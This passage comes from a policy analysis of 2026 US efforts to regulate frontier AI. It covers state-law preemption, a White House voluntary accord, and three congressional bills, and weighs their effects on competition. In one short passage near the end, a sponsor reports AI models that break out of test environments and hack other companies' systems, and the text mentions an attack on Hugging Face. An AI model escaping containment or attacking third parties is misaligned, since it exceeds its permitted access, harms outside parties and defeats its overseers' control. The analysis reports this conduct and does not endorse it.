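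Supporters of an override say that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and weakens American leadership in AI. In July 2026, Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, and used this argument for it (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill was narrower than the draft and would have taken precedence only over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

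Opponents of the Great American AI Act objected for different reasons. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal" that did nothing about discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or harm to young people's mental health, Gizmodo reported. Its policy counsel argued that Congress would take away the states' tools and rely on federal safeguards that did not yet exist. AI safety groups liked the draft's audits. But NetChoice, an industry group, disliked them because they might expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

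The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weak for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three state laws so similar that they form a national standard in practice, although developers still face different agencies and audit rules. All three let a company comply by following an equivalent federal standard. Congress could therefore give developers a single set of rules without overriding state law, as long as those rules were strong enough. Illinois would accept only a federal standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own.

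The argument is stronger for AI laws on other subjects, where states differ more. California and Illinois seem to accept it within their own borders, since both bar cities from regulating frontier AI.

A federal override of state laws would probably do little to increase the number of frontier developers, because the main duties it removed would apply only to companies that are already large. The Great American AI Act would have set a lower revenue threshold of $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company with revenue between $50 million and $500 million could therefore have faced more duties under the federal draft than under the state laws it would have replaced.

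By December the override had disappeared from all three leading federal proposals. Bullock traces the White House's new interest in AI risk to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. That announcement cannot fully explain why lawmakers gave up the override, because Obernolte and Trahan still included one in July. The backlash probably contributed, as it did in October when Anthropic promised to revise the override in its own draft bill. The November elections might also have contributed, since most sponsors of the new proposals are Democrats, whose party takes control of Congress in January.

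### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, PPC Land reported. He followed it with the accord of 29 September.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking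 responsibility for safety.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It leaves out the slowdown Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier, and Gan finds that it does not slow the race. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model two months later.

These omissions matter less if the government can pressure the companies in other ways. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes the administration's current practice as an informal version of approving models before release. Such an unwritten rule can be effective but is easy to abuse. A company that has angered the president cannot know what standard its next model has to meet, and may have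 no formal decision to challenge in court.

The accord itself is unlikely to change the number of developers, because it doesn't limit that number and the signatories can easily afford auditors. An informal approval process could reduce the number if officials favoured companies they already knew.

Much of the accord's content came from safety arguments, since safety researchers had been asking for outside evaluators for years. The evidence that these arguments persuaded Trump to act is weaker, as he had called fear of an AI takeover a hoax fifteen days before the signing. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, so recent incidents are a more likely cause than warnings.

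On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In official documents, the new term would cover both spam filters and systems far more capable than any human. Officials can evidently use the vocabulary of people who fear superintelligence without accepting their proposals.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws and, unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, none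 would ban superintelligence.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government could block a model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |
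| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | The regulator could require them |

The MONITOR Act is the most likely of the three bills to reduce the number of developers. A company that already sells a successful model can keep earning money while it waits for approval of the next one, but a newcomer has nothing to sell until its first model is approved. Long queues would increase that disadvantage. Khan said of OpenAI's proposals in June that a requirement to test every frontier model is effective only if the government has enough staff to keep up. With only about five frontier developers, Khan thought, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over the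 independent organisations in the other two bills.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside a company would test a model before the company used it internally. The tests would therefore also cover models that the public never uses, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

The revised FRONTIER Act would interfere least with competition. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a new company would mainly have to pay for evaluations.

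The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the regulator make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into development. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

How a growth limit affected competition would depend on how the regulator wrote the limit. Suppose a leading model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's scores 50. Under a limit of 20 per cent a year, they could reach about 173 and 86 after three years. The leader would still score twice as high, and the gap would have grown from 50 points to 86. A challenger could catch up only if the regulator gave companies behind the frontier a looser limit.

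The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Unlike audit costs, liability costs would rise with the damage a company's AI caused, so in an ordinary year they would not necessarily be a heavier burden on small companies than on large ones. But a single large judgment could bankrupt a small developer, and that risk might make investors hesitate to fund small developers.

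Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. If Amodei was right in September that a swarm of AI agents could become catastrophically dangerous within six to twelve months, only the emergency power would take effect in time.

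The sponsors cite both incidents and warnings as reasons for the draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer mentions recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Their statements don't show which mattered more, but the provisions give some indication. The liability rule closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, and lawmakers might have written it even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

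The growth limits are harder to explain by incidents, because no known incident involved AI that designed its own successor without human help. The sponsors probably took the idea from people who warn about recursive self-improvement. These limits are the clearest sign in the three proposals that a safety argument shaped a provision, though they are still only in draft. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models reached the governor but did not become law, and no state has enacted such a ban since.
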